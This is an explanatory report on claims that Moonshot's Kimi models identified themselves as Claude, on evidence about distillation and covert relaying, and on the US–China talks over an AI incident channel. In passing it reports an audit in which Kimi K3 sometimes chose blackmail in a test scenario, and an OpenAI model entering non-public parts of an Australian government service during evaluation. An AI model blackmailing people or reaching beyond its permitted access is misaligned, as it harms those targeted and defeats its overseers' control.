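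Kimi K3 also called itself Claude at first. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that K3 answered "Claude" in 4 of 10 runs when asked who it was on 17 July 2026, the day after its launch. None of the other six models tested gave a wrong name without prompting. With only ten runs, K3's true rate could have been anywhere from about 17% to 69%. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi quotes a user who put the rate at one in ten. The wording of the question probably explains part of the gap, since the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that a single phrasing produced most of K3's Claude answers.

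On 20 July the researchers repeated their test on the same service and got no Claude answers in 40 tries. They suspected that Moonshot had fixed the problem on its servers. The newest figures, in ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, show that Kimi K2.6 identified itself correctly 99.7% of the time and K3.1 Pro, released after Bessent's interview, 100% of the time, across 2,100 answers in ten languages. So by the time Bessent described the problem, Moonshot had largely removed it from its own service. The older weights are still in circulation, and people who run K2.5 may keep getting "Claude" answers for years.

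### Four possible causes

A model states whichever name its training and the text it has been given make most likely, rather than looking its name up. That name can be Claude for several reasons.

One possible explanation is that Kimi was trained on Claude's answers, as Bessent implied. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* suggests that a company doing this in secret might not be able to hide it by replacing "Claude" with "Kimi" before training. The researchers collected several models' answers to 1,000 everyday questions, dropped every item that mentioned a model or an AI lab, and trained other models on the rest. OLMo-3-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, called itself Claude in 2.8% of its answers after training on replies written by people, and in 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's replies.

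A model seems to adopt Claude's name along with its writing style. It learns from the web what Claude's writing looks like and that its author is called Claude, so when it learns to write that way, it also tends to give that name. The researchers checked this by rewriting the Sonnet answers in "caveman" English. Nearly all of the effect disappeared in two of the three models they tried, but a little under half remained in DeepSeek-V3.1, so the content of the answers may matter as well. They ran each set-up only once, asking 22 identity questions eight times each, so small differences between models may be noise.

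The experiment complicates both sides' arguments. It shows that careful scrubbing does not always hide distillation, but also that training on a thousand harmless answers can be enough to change the name a model gives itself. A developer could get that many answers from a public dataset without opening any fraudulent accounts.

Ordinary web text is another possible cause, because it now contains many published conversations with chatbots. Before OLMo-3-32B was trained to act as an assistant, it called itself Claude in 4% of its answers and a GPT model in 25.6%. The GPT figure fits the model's training text, which mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times.

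If web text were the only cause, Kimi should call itself ChatGPT more often than Claude. Its consistent choice of Claude is the best argument for a more specific cause in its training. However, *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* notes that developers often train their models not to answer "ChatGPT", because that mistake used to be so common. In Greenblatt's tests, K3's written reasoning mentioned OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic as a creator to avoid. Claude may just be the next most likely answer when ChatGPT is suppressed.

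Claude also misidentifies itself. ZenMux found that Claude Opus 4.8 named itself correctly in only 67.3% of its answers in simplified Chinese, and that the wrong name it gave most often across all languages was DeepSeek. If Kimi's answer were proof of copying, the same reasoning would show that Anthropic copied DeepSeek.

A model can also get its name from instructions placed before the user's message. In Moonshot's app, those instructions give the right name. In a conversation Moonshot AI published as *Which Model Are You?*, Kimi K2.5 says it knows what it is because its instructions include "You are Kimi K2.5". But people also run Kimi inside software built for Claude. According to China-US Focus, Moonshot's developer service is compatible with Anthropic's, and a user can point a Claude tool at Kimi by changing one web address. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach used K3 inside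 Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic wrote that tool's instructions for Claude, so we would learn very little from K3 answering "I'm Claude" there.

Models vary in how easily they accept a wrong name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easily confused about whether they were Claude, while four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials. K3 also reasons before it answers, so the confusion seen in simpler models does not fully explain its mistake. Instructions don't look like the main cause either. When the researchers behind the July test told K3 that it was Claude, it agreed in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with 4 of 10 without that instruction.

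Lastly, Moonshot may have relayed the question to Claude, which then wrote the answer. The ten undated days of relaying may have overlapped with the July test. But relaying would not reliably produce the name Claude. A company that wanted to hide the switch would probably tell Claude to call itself Kimi, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 10 of 10 runs when its instructions said "you are Kimi". The name given in an answer may therefore not match the model that wrote it, whether that model is Claude or Kimi.

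### Asking a disconnected copy

The cleanest test is to download Kimi's weights, run them on a machine with no internet connection, and ask "Who are you?" with no other instructions. If the model still answers "Claude", the cause can't be relaying or hidden instructions. It could still be training on Claude's answers or on web text, since both change the weights.

No published test of this kind is known for Kimi K3. The closest is *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), which compared Moonshot's service with the official weights running on the servers of another company, Together. The audit reports no identity questions, but in a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, K3 misbehaved in 4% of runs on Moonshot's service and in 22% to 26% on Together's. Reasoning was switched on for Moonshot's runs and off for Together's, and Moonshot also filtered requests, so the host alone may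 not explain the gap. A fair identity test would have to keep those settings the same.

It would also settle a doubt about the July results. The researchers sent K3 no instructions, but Moonshot may have added some. Willison found that Moonshot's service counted the single word "hi" as 86 tokens, which suggests about 85 tokens of hidden text, and K3 refused to reveal it. The 190-model survey used a similar check to screen out services, expecting "hi" to count as no more than about ten tokens. If the hidden text told K3 that it was Kimi, the model called itself Claude despite its instructions. If Moonshot's fix a few days later was only a firmer instruction, the weights it released on 27 July should still answer "Claude" without such an instruction.

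Telling the two kinds of training apart is harder. Greenblatt put the same questions to a Qwen model and a GPT model, which learned from much the same web text, and neither called itself Claude in 48 attempts. This suggests that web text doesn't make every model call itself Claude. It could still be the cause in Kimi's case, because developers differ in what they filter out and in how much they train a model to give its own name.

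Greenblatt also wrote the first words of K3's answer and let the model continue. K3 completed the answer with dated labels such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which Anthropic uses to identify its models to software developers. According to *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, real Claude models never give these labels when describing themselves, so K3 probably did not get them from relaying or from ordinary chats with Claude. Records from Anthropic's developer service would contain the labels, which makes the labels better evidence of distillation than the name "Claude" alone. But programmers also publish code containing such labels, so K3 could have learned them from the web.

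### Does Kimi write like Claude?

If Moonshot trained K3 on millions of Claude's answers, one might expect K3 to sound like Claude, and some users thought it did. thezvi collected their reports that K3, like Claude, ended its reasoning with decisions about formatting and gave a lower chance of the AI bubble bursting when the question involved investing in Anthropic. The user who reported the one-in-ten rate also compared many models' texts statistically and called the result very suspicious.

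The July researchers counted specific habits and got a different result. In tests that tempted a model to lie, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its responses. K3 did so in 11%, and GPT-5.2 never did. K3 used em dashes in 95% of its responses, close to GPT-5.2's 92%, while Sonnet used none. On personality questionnaires, K3 matched Sonnet on seven of eight measures, but GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, matched Sonnet almost as well.

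The researchers chose these markers by hand and compared K3 with a Sonnet model, whereas Anthropic says Moonshot's relayed requests went mostly to Opus. Even so, the counts don't support the idea that Kimi is Claude under another name. Greenblatt found that K3 wrote about its values much as Claude does but reasoned in a style closer to that of OpenAI's models. Moonshot could have trained K3 on both companies' models, as the American security agencies allege, or web text and Moonshot's own methods could together have produced a similar blend.

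### How far the answer should move an observer

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 200 AI models, and that the developers of 100 of them covertly distilled Claude. Of those 100 models, 40 sometimes call themselves Claude, and the developers of the other 60 trained the habit out. Of the 100 models that weren't covertly distilled from Claude, 10 sometimes call themselves Claude for innocent reasons, such as web text or stray instructions.

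An observer who knows nothing else about a model should start out 50% confident that its developer covertly distilled Claude. If the model then says "I am Claude", the observer's confidence should rise to 80%, because 40 of the 50 models that say this come from covert distillers. If innocent causes affected 30 models instead of 10, it would rise only to about 57%.

Innocent causes are clearly not negligible. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models claimed the wrong developer, and four of them named Anthropic at least once. Those four came from ByteDance, the French company Mistral, and two American developers, the Allen Institute for AI and Prime Intellect. The French and American developers are not among the Chinese labs that Anthropic accused. Some of these three may have trained openly on Claude's answers, which would lead their models to name Anthropic without any covert campaign. *STEMMA*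 (2026) used a series of adversarial prompts to disrupt how models identify themselves, and found that the models that misidentified themselves mostly claimed to come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

A model's correctly naming itself is also only weak evidence that its developer is not a covert distiller. In the hypothetical group, 60 of the 150 models that never say "Claude" come from covert distillers, so a correct answer lowers the observer's belief only from 50% to 40%. K3.1 Pro's perfect score therefore does little to clear Moonshot. Meituan's LongCat model, which named Anthropic in 41.2% of its answers to ZenMux, is more suspect on this measure than any current Kimi model, but that result is not enough to conclude that Meituan is a covert distiller.

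Asking the same model a thousand times gives a better estimate of how often it says "Claude", but the answers share the same underlying cause, so they should not count as a thousand separate pieces of evidence. Someone already convinced by Anthropic's records would also learn less from the answers. Under the first set of numbers, their belief would rise from 90% to about 97%.

Kimi's answers give modest support to the charge that Moonshot trained on Claude's output. The dated labels and Kimi's consistent choice of Claude over ChatGPT are stronger evidence than the name alone. The answers don't show whether Moonshot obtained that output covertly. They also provide no evidence about whether Chinese data reached Anthropic, because training on Claude's output doesn't send Kimi users' text to Anthropic. Even if Moonshot did relay somebody's "Who are you?" to Claude, the reply would show only that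 this one question had reached Claude, not that anyone's camera footage or passwords had.

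## How Bessent used the claim to argue for a US–China warning system

Bessent brought up Kimi to explain why he expected China to cooperate on AI safety. He told Allen that he planned to propose a process for the United States and China to notify each other if something went wrong with AI, and that he thought Beijing would agree. Brown linked the plan to what Bessent called China's realisation that its own open models were a bigger threat than it had thought. Bessent used the Kimi incident as his example of how China found this out.

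Such a channel would let one government warn the other, for example, about an AI agent that had broken into computers. It would not limit what either country could build, which made it easy for the Trump administration to propose. Trump had resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that this would help China catch up, as Sedensky reported in *Bessent* (2026).

### The steps of the argument

Bessent did not set the argument out in order, and his reported remarks leave out several steps that it needs:

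| Step | Did Bessent state it? |
|---|---|
| The Kimi incident helped show Beijing how powerful its open models are | Yes |
| Chinese models are 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones and can spread anywhere without guardrails | Yes |
| Both countries therefore face uncontrolled AI agents and attackers who work for no government | Partly: he named these risks as subjects of his talks with He |
| Someone will notice an incident and tell their own government | No |
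| That government will pass the warning on quickly and honestly | No |
| The other government can use the warning to limit the harm | No |
| The two governments should notify each other when something goes wrong | Yes |

Guardrails are safeguards such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Bessent exaggerated when he said that Chinese models have none, since Moonshot filters requests on its own service, as Agarwal's audit of K3 noted. But his description is close to the truth for downloaded copies, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters and retrain it to stop refusing.

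A warning system would probably help more with uncontrolled agents than with non-state attackers. If an agent escapes during a company's test, the company may notice, and it knows what the agent can do. A quick warning could help the other country block the agent and understand that nobody had ordered an attack. But no company monitors a criminal group running a downloaded copy of K3. Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government would know the group's plans, so Beijing would have nothing to report until somebody detected the attack.

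Bessent has also given a different reason for China's willingness to talk. In May he said that the United States could have full discussions with China about AI "because we are in the lead", according to CNBC's (2026) transcript. He doubted that the same discussions would happen if China were that far ahead, but he didn't say which side would lose interest. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, took him to mean that Beijing was interested because of the American lead.

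Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators, by contrast, said before the September summit that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Each side has an interest in saying that the other needs the talks.

China could be talking both because it is worried about its own models and because the United States is ahead. Worry about its own models should make China keener on a warning system as those models improve, but if it is talking only because of the American lead, it may lose interest as the gap closes. By Bessent's estimate, the gap is already small. He has not said which motive he thinks matters more.

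### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

The idea began as a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Bessent told CNBC from the leaders' summit in Beijing on 14 May that the two countries would set it up. Officials were worried at the time that criminals or terrorists could use Anthropic's Mythos to disrupt the financial system. Bessent did not mention reporting accidents in the interview. The official summaries of the summit give little indication of how far the protocol got. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither government's summary explicitly mentioned technology competition.

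Moonshot made the goal from May harder to reach when it released K3's weights in July, because anyone, including criminals, can download them. Having the two countries notify each other of incidents is a more modest aim, since it leaves companies free to publish their models and deals only with what happens afterwards.

Bessent and He also held a video call in July to prepare for Xi's visit. In a written statement to Axios afterwards, Bessent discussed rare earths, farm products and the planned boards for trade and investment, but did not mention AI (*Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*). If the two men discussed an AI channel, neither side made it public.

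By 16 September AI was on the agenda. Bessent said in a statement that the United States remained the leader in AI and was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). He also wanted to avoid "bifurcation", a split between the two countries' AI systems. He expected the talks to cover both open and closed models.

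Bessent met He in New York that weekend and told reporters on Sunday 20 September that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Comparing AI to other cross-border activity, he said the two leading AI powers needed to be more transparent with each other. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua said only that the two men had discussed AI issues. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States kept its chip export controls out of the talks, and Beijing did not say at the time whether it accepted the proposal.

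Sedensky does not report Bessent mentioning Kimi in New York, although Anthropic had published its threat report ten days earlier. Bessent may have raised the case privately with He. But he publicly proposed the mechanism about two weeks before he cited Kimi as a reason for it, so the incident seems more like an example he used to support the idea than the source of it.

After Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, both governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. The American text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes both as being about "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls them the "AI Dialogue"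 and a channel for "AI incidents".

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which differ slightly. The White House said the countries had "established" the dialogue, while China said they had agreed to establish it. Both governments said only that the countries had agreed to set up the channel.

On 25 September, a few hours before the White House published its summary, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The announcement didn't really disprove this, since each government had issued a short statement rather than signing a detailed agreement. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communications. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that such working-level mechanisms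 could make the relationship more stable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

### Why Bessent still had something to propose in October

Brown's article appeared a week after the summit under a headline saying the United States was going to propose an AI notification system. By then Bessent had proposed one, and both governments had agreed to set up a channel.

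Most likely, the leaders had agreed to have a channel but not on how it would work. They had not publicly settled who would send a warning, what it should contain or how quickly it had to arrive, so Bessent could still propose those details in October. Brown's article fits this reading, since it describes the September talks as covering a "communication channel" and the new plan as a "notification process".

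Brown may also have presented an older plan as new. The article says Bessent and He had discussed a channel before Xi's visit, but it does not mention that Trump and Xi then agreed to establish one. Under either explanation, Bessent's prediction that Beijing would agree was fairly safe, because Beijing had already accepted the principle.

### Shenzhen and after

Bessent was still describing the arrangements as unfinished in a speech in New York on November 10. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reports that he said the two countries were establishing the dialogue. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said they had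 agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents. According to the same article, after agreeing to the alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Bessent was more cautious about China in the speech than in the October interview. He warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", and nothing he outlined would commit either country to slowing down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

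A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments would have to report, or what either should do after an alert. China's summary of the September agreement also omitted the work on testing and human control that Bessent expected.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen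 (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later neither side had explained how that would work.

An incident channel is useless unless both governments use it, whereas each could keep a promise about military decisions without telling the other anything. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was open or published rules for it.

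In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) discusses the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center as a possible model for a warning system. The United States set it up in 1987 under an agreement with the Soviet Union, and the American and Russian centres keep a line open around the clock. Al-Sayed thinks Trump and Xi could follow this example if they avoid its limitations. One difficulty is that the United States and China have no agreed definition of an AI incident, and often only the company running the AI model can tell that one has happened. Nuclear powers can easily agree on what a missile launch is, and their satellites can detect one.

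### The Kimi leak as a test case

If the channel had been working in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic is right about what Moonshot did, Moonshot would have known that it was relaying customers' requests to Claude, but it had reason to keep quiet. Its customers couldn't tell, and the Chinese authorities probably didn't know either, since their reported investigation followed Anthropic's public report. The warning would therefore probably have had to come from Anthropic, which had the requests on its servers.

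Anthropic would have had to tell the American government, which would then have decided whether to tell China. It isn't clear that the channel would cover this. As EconoTimes describes Bessent's plan, each government would notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. Kimi is a Chinese model, so the duty would seem to fall on Beijing, which did not know about the leak. Claude is an American model, but it had worked normally. The useful warning would have come from the United States and described a Chinese company's behaviour, so the rules would need to cover incidents a country detects as well as those its own models cause.

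The governments would also need to agree on what triggers a warning. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security, without saying whose. The leak threatened China's security much more than America's. A threshold based on volume would work poorly because most of the relayed requests were presumably harmless, while a single working password could do serious damage. A threshold based on content would be more accurate, but someone at Anthropic would have to read the customers' requests to apply it, and China would be unlikely to want an American company to read them more closely.

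Beijing may also want a wider definition of an incident than Washington does. China's spy chief warned in September that AI could fuel information and "cognitive" warfare against the government, Brown notes. If Beijing counted AI-written political criticism as an incident, it could use the channel to complain about speech that is legal in the United States.

The United States would not want to reveal how Anthropic detects proxy accounts or whether an American intelligence agency had copies of the data. China would not want to confirm which documents were genuine or whether the user with the camera footage worked for the PLA, because confirming either would make the leaked material more valuable.

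A useful warning could be short, giving only the name of the service, the dates and a list of the companies whose passwords had leaked, so that they could change them. China would not have to confirm anything. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has similarly suggested starting cooperation with limited exchanges of technical information that give away nothing sensitive. A private message would have an advantage over Anthropic's public report because it could name the affected companies. The report did not name them, and doing so publicly could have drawn attackers to them before they had changed their passwords.

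Anthropic could also have contacted those companies itself, and may have done so. But it has no commercial business in China, and a Chinese company might well ignore an unexpected message about its passwords from an American AI lab. A warning sent through the Chinese government would be harder to ignore.

The harder problem is that the United States might not want to send the warning. Leaked Chinese military data is useful to American intelligence, and a warning would prompt China to stop the leak. In 張's account, Bessent described the data that Kimi sent back as very helpful, though it isn't clear to whom. An official who sees a leak as helpful has less reason to report it. China would also be tempted to stay silent if American secrets turned up on a Chinese company's servers.

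### How well the Kimi case supports the proposal

The Kimi case is a poor example of the dangers that Bessent and He discussed. According to Anthropic, people at Moonshot chose to relay the requests and hid this. No model escaped anyone's control, and no criminal or terrorist used one in an attack. A warning system works best for accidents that both sides want to stop. Companies rarely report their own deceptions, so their government may have no information to pass on.

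The incident also doesn't show that Kimi is powerful. If Claude answered the requests in Kimi's place, the customers were seeing what Claude could do. A Chinese official who read Anthropic's report might reasonably conclude that Moonshot's own model wasn't good enough for some of its customers. K3's test results in July were much better evidence that Chinese models are strong. Bessent may have meant that the leak showed how powerful AI is in general, or how many secrets people type into it, but neither point is specific to open models.

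Because Kimi's weights are open, the people whose data leaked could have run their own copies instead of using Moonshot's service, which might have prevented the leak. Open models create the risk Bessent described, since attackers can use them without supervision, but this leak is not an example of it.

The news also reached China without a government channel, since anyone in Beijing could read Anthropic's report. A channel would have helped only if it had delivered the warning earlier or in more detail than Anthropic could safely publish.

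Bessent's best reply would be that the case shows how an AI failure in one country can be noticed first in the other. Chinese data was leaking from a Chinese company's service, and an American company was better placed to see it than anyone in the Chinese government. The same could happen with a real loss of control. An agent that escaped from a lab in one country might damage computers in another, whose owners would see the break-in without knowing its cause.

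A similar incident has already happened. OpenAI said that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese government system, Beijing could easily have suspected American spies, and a prompt explanation from Washington could have prevented a dangerous misunderstanding.

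The Australian case supports Bessent's conclusion much better than the Kimi leak does. A model went where it shouldn't have, the victim was a foreign government, and the developer could explain what had happened. The case is also close to a danger Christopher LaRoche described in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one country could misread a technical event as an attack.

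In both cases, a private firm held the important information, so a government channel would also depend heavily on companies. Bessent told Allen that the American government's reviews of AI models were voluntary, although the administration reserved the right to intervene if a lab went ahead despite safety concerns. A voluntary system may be enough when a company wants to publicise an incident, as Anthropic did when it accused a rival, but it is less reliable when the incident would embarrass the company. For the channel to work well, each government would need a dependable way to learn about embarrassing incidents from its own AI labs.

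### Accusing China of theft while asking it to cooperate

Bessent's charge that Chinese companies steal from American ones makes the channel harder to use. If the United States warned China about a leak like this one, it would also be accusing Moonshot of relaying requests through fraudulent accounts. China could not fully confirm the warning without supporting the American case against one of its leading AI companies. Moonshot would have even less reason to open its records, because the United States has threatened sanctions over distillation and might use any admission as evidence.

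China agreed to the channel in principle despite the accusations. The security agencies' advisory, Anthropic's threat report and Bessent's testimony to Congress all came in the three weeks before the September announcement. The two governments also reached their understandings in Shenzhen just after the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, according to BigGo Finance. They can evidently argue and negotiate at the same time. But China risks little by agreeing to set up a channel, and would risk more by answering an embarrassing warning about one of its own companies.

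The charge may help Bessent defend talks with Beijing to Americans who distrust China, because it shows him taking a tough line on theft. By saying that Chinese users' secrets had leaked too, he also gave Beijing a reason to care about covert relaying that is unrelated to protecting American companies.

Bessent could make more of that shared interest by separating the two complaints, which he combined in the October interview. A warning could report only that a service had exposed customers' data, leaving the argument over who copied whose model to the trade negotiators. The negotiators did something similar in New York when they left chip controls out of the AI talks.

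## How China, the companies and others responded

Neither the Chinese government nor Moonshot nor Anthropic is known to have replied directly to Bessent's claim that Kimi sent Chinese data to Anthropic. Chinese officials had already answered the older charge of theft in July and September, and a Chinese news site reused one of those answers after his interview. China's internet regulator was investigating the alleged leak before he spoke, but no findings are known.

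### Chinese coverage of the interview

On 4 October, 观察者网 reported the interview under a headline that accused Bessent of smearing Chinese AI models. The site quoted him on theft and on Kimi calling itself Claude, then rebutted him with a Commerce Ministry spokesperson's statement, which it dated to 10 September. A reader could easily have thought that the ministry had already answered everything Bessent said about Kimi.

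Xinhua carried the ministry's statement at 11:46 p.m. Beijing time on 9 September, a day before the date 观察者网 gave. The spokesperson was answering a question about the American security agencies' advisory on distillation. China Youth Daily's website reprinted the statement on 10 September, and 观察者网 may have taken its date from a reprint like this one. It was still morning in Washington when Xinhua carried the statement, so the spokesperson spoke before Anthropic published its threat report and about three weeks before Bessent's interview. The statement deals only with distillation and can't have been a response to the claim about Kimi users' data.

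观察者网 did not mention that claim. It may have worked from the short clip Axios posted, in which Bessent says Kimi thinks it is Claude. It may also have considered Chinese military secrets on an American company's servers too sensitive a subject, particularly while a regulator was investigating.

Chinese readers could still find some coverage of the allegation. On 12 September, the business news outlet Caixin reported it in *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), which means roughly "Anthropic says Chinese models leaked Chinese users' data to its model for 'distillation' training". Caixin named DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot. Beneath the headline it put the Commerce Ministry's rejection of the distillation charges, which again predated the allegation about users' data and so did not address it.

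The official silence about the data does not imply agreement. The interview came out during China's week-long National Day holiday, when ministries hold few press briefings. A ministry might also avoid commenting on a case that a regulator is still investigating, and Beijing has little reason to discuss which of its secrets an American company may hold.

### Which claims the replies addressed

The main responses before and after the interview dealt with different parts of what Bessent said:

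| Date in 2026 | Response | What prompted it | Theft | Kimi's identity | Chinese data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Commerce Ministry statement | American threats of sanctions | Rejected | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 9 September | Commerce Ministry statement | Security agencies' advisory | Rejected | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 9 September | Foreign Ministry briefing | Distillation accusations | Rejected | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
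| 11 September (reported) | Moonshot declined to comment | Anthropic's threat report | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| 22 September (reported) | Regulator's investigation | Anthropic's threat report | Not the focus | Not the focus | Under investigation |
| 4 October | 观察者网 article | Bessent's interview | Rejected | Reported without comment | Omitted |

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said at the briefing that China's progress in AI came from scientific self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Sputnik. She asked the United States to stop making false accusations and said the two countries should work together more.

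No one in China is known to have responded to the remark that Kimi thinks it is Claude. By October, Moonshot had largely stopped Kimi from identifying itself as Claude on Moonshot's own service, which may be the closest thing to a response.

### The Chinese government's defence of distillation

The Commerce Ministry issued its July statement after Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and Bessent threatened sanctions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the Chinese government's first direct response. But China was already rejecting the charge three days before the statement and insisting that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

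China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. CSET's translation of the statement uses the phrase "baseless excuses" for sanctions. The ministry's own English version, *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, uses the harsher word "fabricated" to describe the grounds, which implies that American officials were lying rather than mistaken.

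One of the ministry's arguments was that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones for the charge to make sense. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that Moonshot built K3 on Fable's answers, and some AI researchers raised it too. It is much weaker against the claim that Moonshot distilled older models.

The ministry also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, a protest that Caixin's *美财政部威胁制裁中国模型 硅谷200家企业联名反对* (2026) also covered. But these companies were defending their access to useful models, and their protest is not evidence of how Moonshot trained Kimi.

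The ministry mainly argued that distillation is common in both countries and that American companies distil Chinese models too. In September it said that American companies' own research reports disclosed this. The claim is true of at least one company, Thinking Machines, which used Kimi K2.5 to generate training data. The September statement described distillation as a neutral technique by which models learn from one another. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry as calling it "a normal technical and commercial issue".

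CSET pointed out that the ministry was flatly rejecting the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that everyone does it. The ministry's July objection, though, was to the charge that Chinese companies were relying on distillation and stealing, which does not rule out that some had distilled an American model. The ministry did not name Moonshot in either statement or say that the company had never trained on Claude's answers.

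Chinese officials seem to have made a similar argument in private. Reuters reported in November, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that they had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

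Both estimates come from people with an interest in the answer. American officials can justify sanctions more easily if copying explains most of China's progress, and Chinese developers would like credit for their own work. A better test would be whether Chinese models start falling further behind as American companies get better at blocking covert access, as they should if distillation is the main cause.

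### Permission and unfair terms

The ministry's comparison between the two countries is weaker on permission. DeepSeek explicitly lets other developers distil its R1 model, according to 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, so an American company that distils an open Chinese model may have the developer's permission. Anthropic forbids its competitors to distil its models, and accuses Moonshot of using fake accounts to do so.

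In September the ministry called some of these restrictions unfair. It said that certain American AI companies were abusing their market position by putting broad geographical limits in their user agreements, and that the distillation charges helped to justify those limits. It named no company, but Anthropic's rule on China fits the description. State media had already targeted Anthropic. On 13 August the state portal China.com.cn published a commentary warning in its title against individual American companies disturbing global AI cooperation for private gain, and listed Anthropic among the keywords.

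This complaint would be more persuasive if Beijing let foreign models in freely. China's internet regulator licenses AI services for the domestic market, as Stan notes, so Anthropic would need a licence to sell Claude to the Chinese public. Still, the ministry has identified a real disagreement about whether a company may choose its customers by country. People who think it may will see the fake accounts as a way of taking what Anthropic had refused to sell, while those who think the restriction is illegitimate will be more inclined to see them as a way around an unfair barrier.

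Some prominent people in the American industry also defend distillation. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told Axios in July that it was a valuable way to learn, but that anyone who broke a contract or violated privacy should answer for it, 林 reports. Huang has a financial interest in the matter, since Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and benefits when there are more of them. His distinction is still useful because the privacy condition would cover Kimi's customers as well as Anthropic.

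Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models and that he objected to doing it without authorisation.

The researchers who defended Moonshot in July mostly objected to the lack of evidence. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that they saw no proof of distillation and that some credited K3's technical innovations. Their criticism was fair at the time, but it concerned the claim about Fable and K3 and came before the allegation that Moonshot relayed its customers' requests.

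### What the companies have said

Moonshot declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the September report, according to 林. DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about its part in the report.

If Anthropic has misidentified the traffic, Moonshot could say that its own models write all of Kimi's answers and that it has never forwarded customers' requests to Claude. The company is not known to have said this. Its refusal to comment is weak evidence either way, because it had strong reasons to keep quiet even if it was innocent. Anything it said could affect the Chinese investigation, and the United States was threatening sanctions over distillation.

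Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed or corrected Bessent's version either. It could settle part of the question by saying whether any relayed Kimi request contained weapons plans, without revealing the plans. When the report came out, three weeks before Bessent's interview, Klein told Reuters that the models had become better at tasks such as optimising missile software, but he was discussing people who used AI directly.

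No other American official is known to have repeated the claim about weapons plans, and no independent security researcher is known to have confirmed that Moonshot relayed requests. Most commentary on the September report is about what would follow if Anthropic's account were true.

林's article advises Taiwanese companies to ask an AI supplier which firms will process their requests, when it switches to another firm's model, and where it stores the data. It also suggests removing working passwords from any material used to test a service. This advice is sensible whether or not Anthropic is right about Moonshot.

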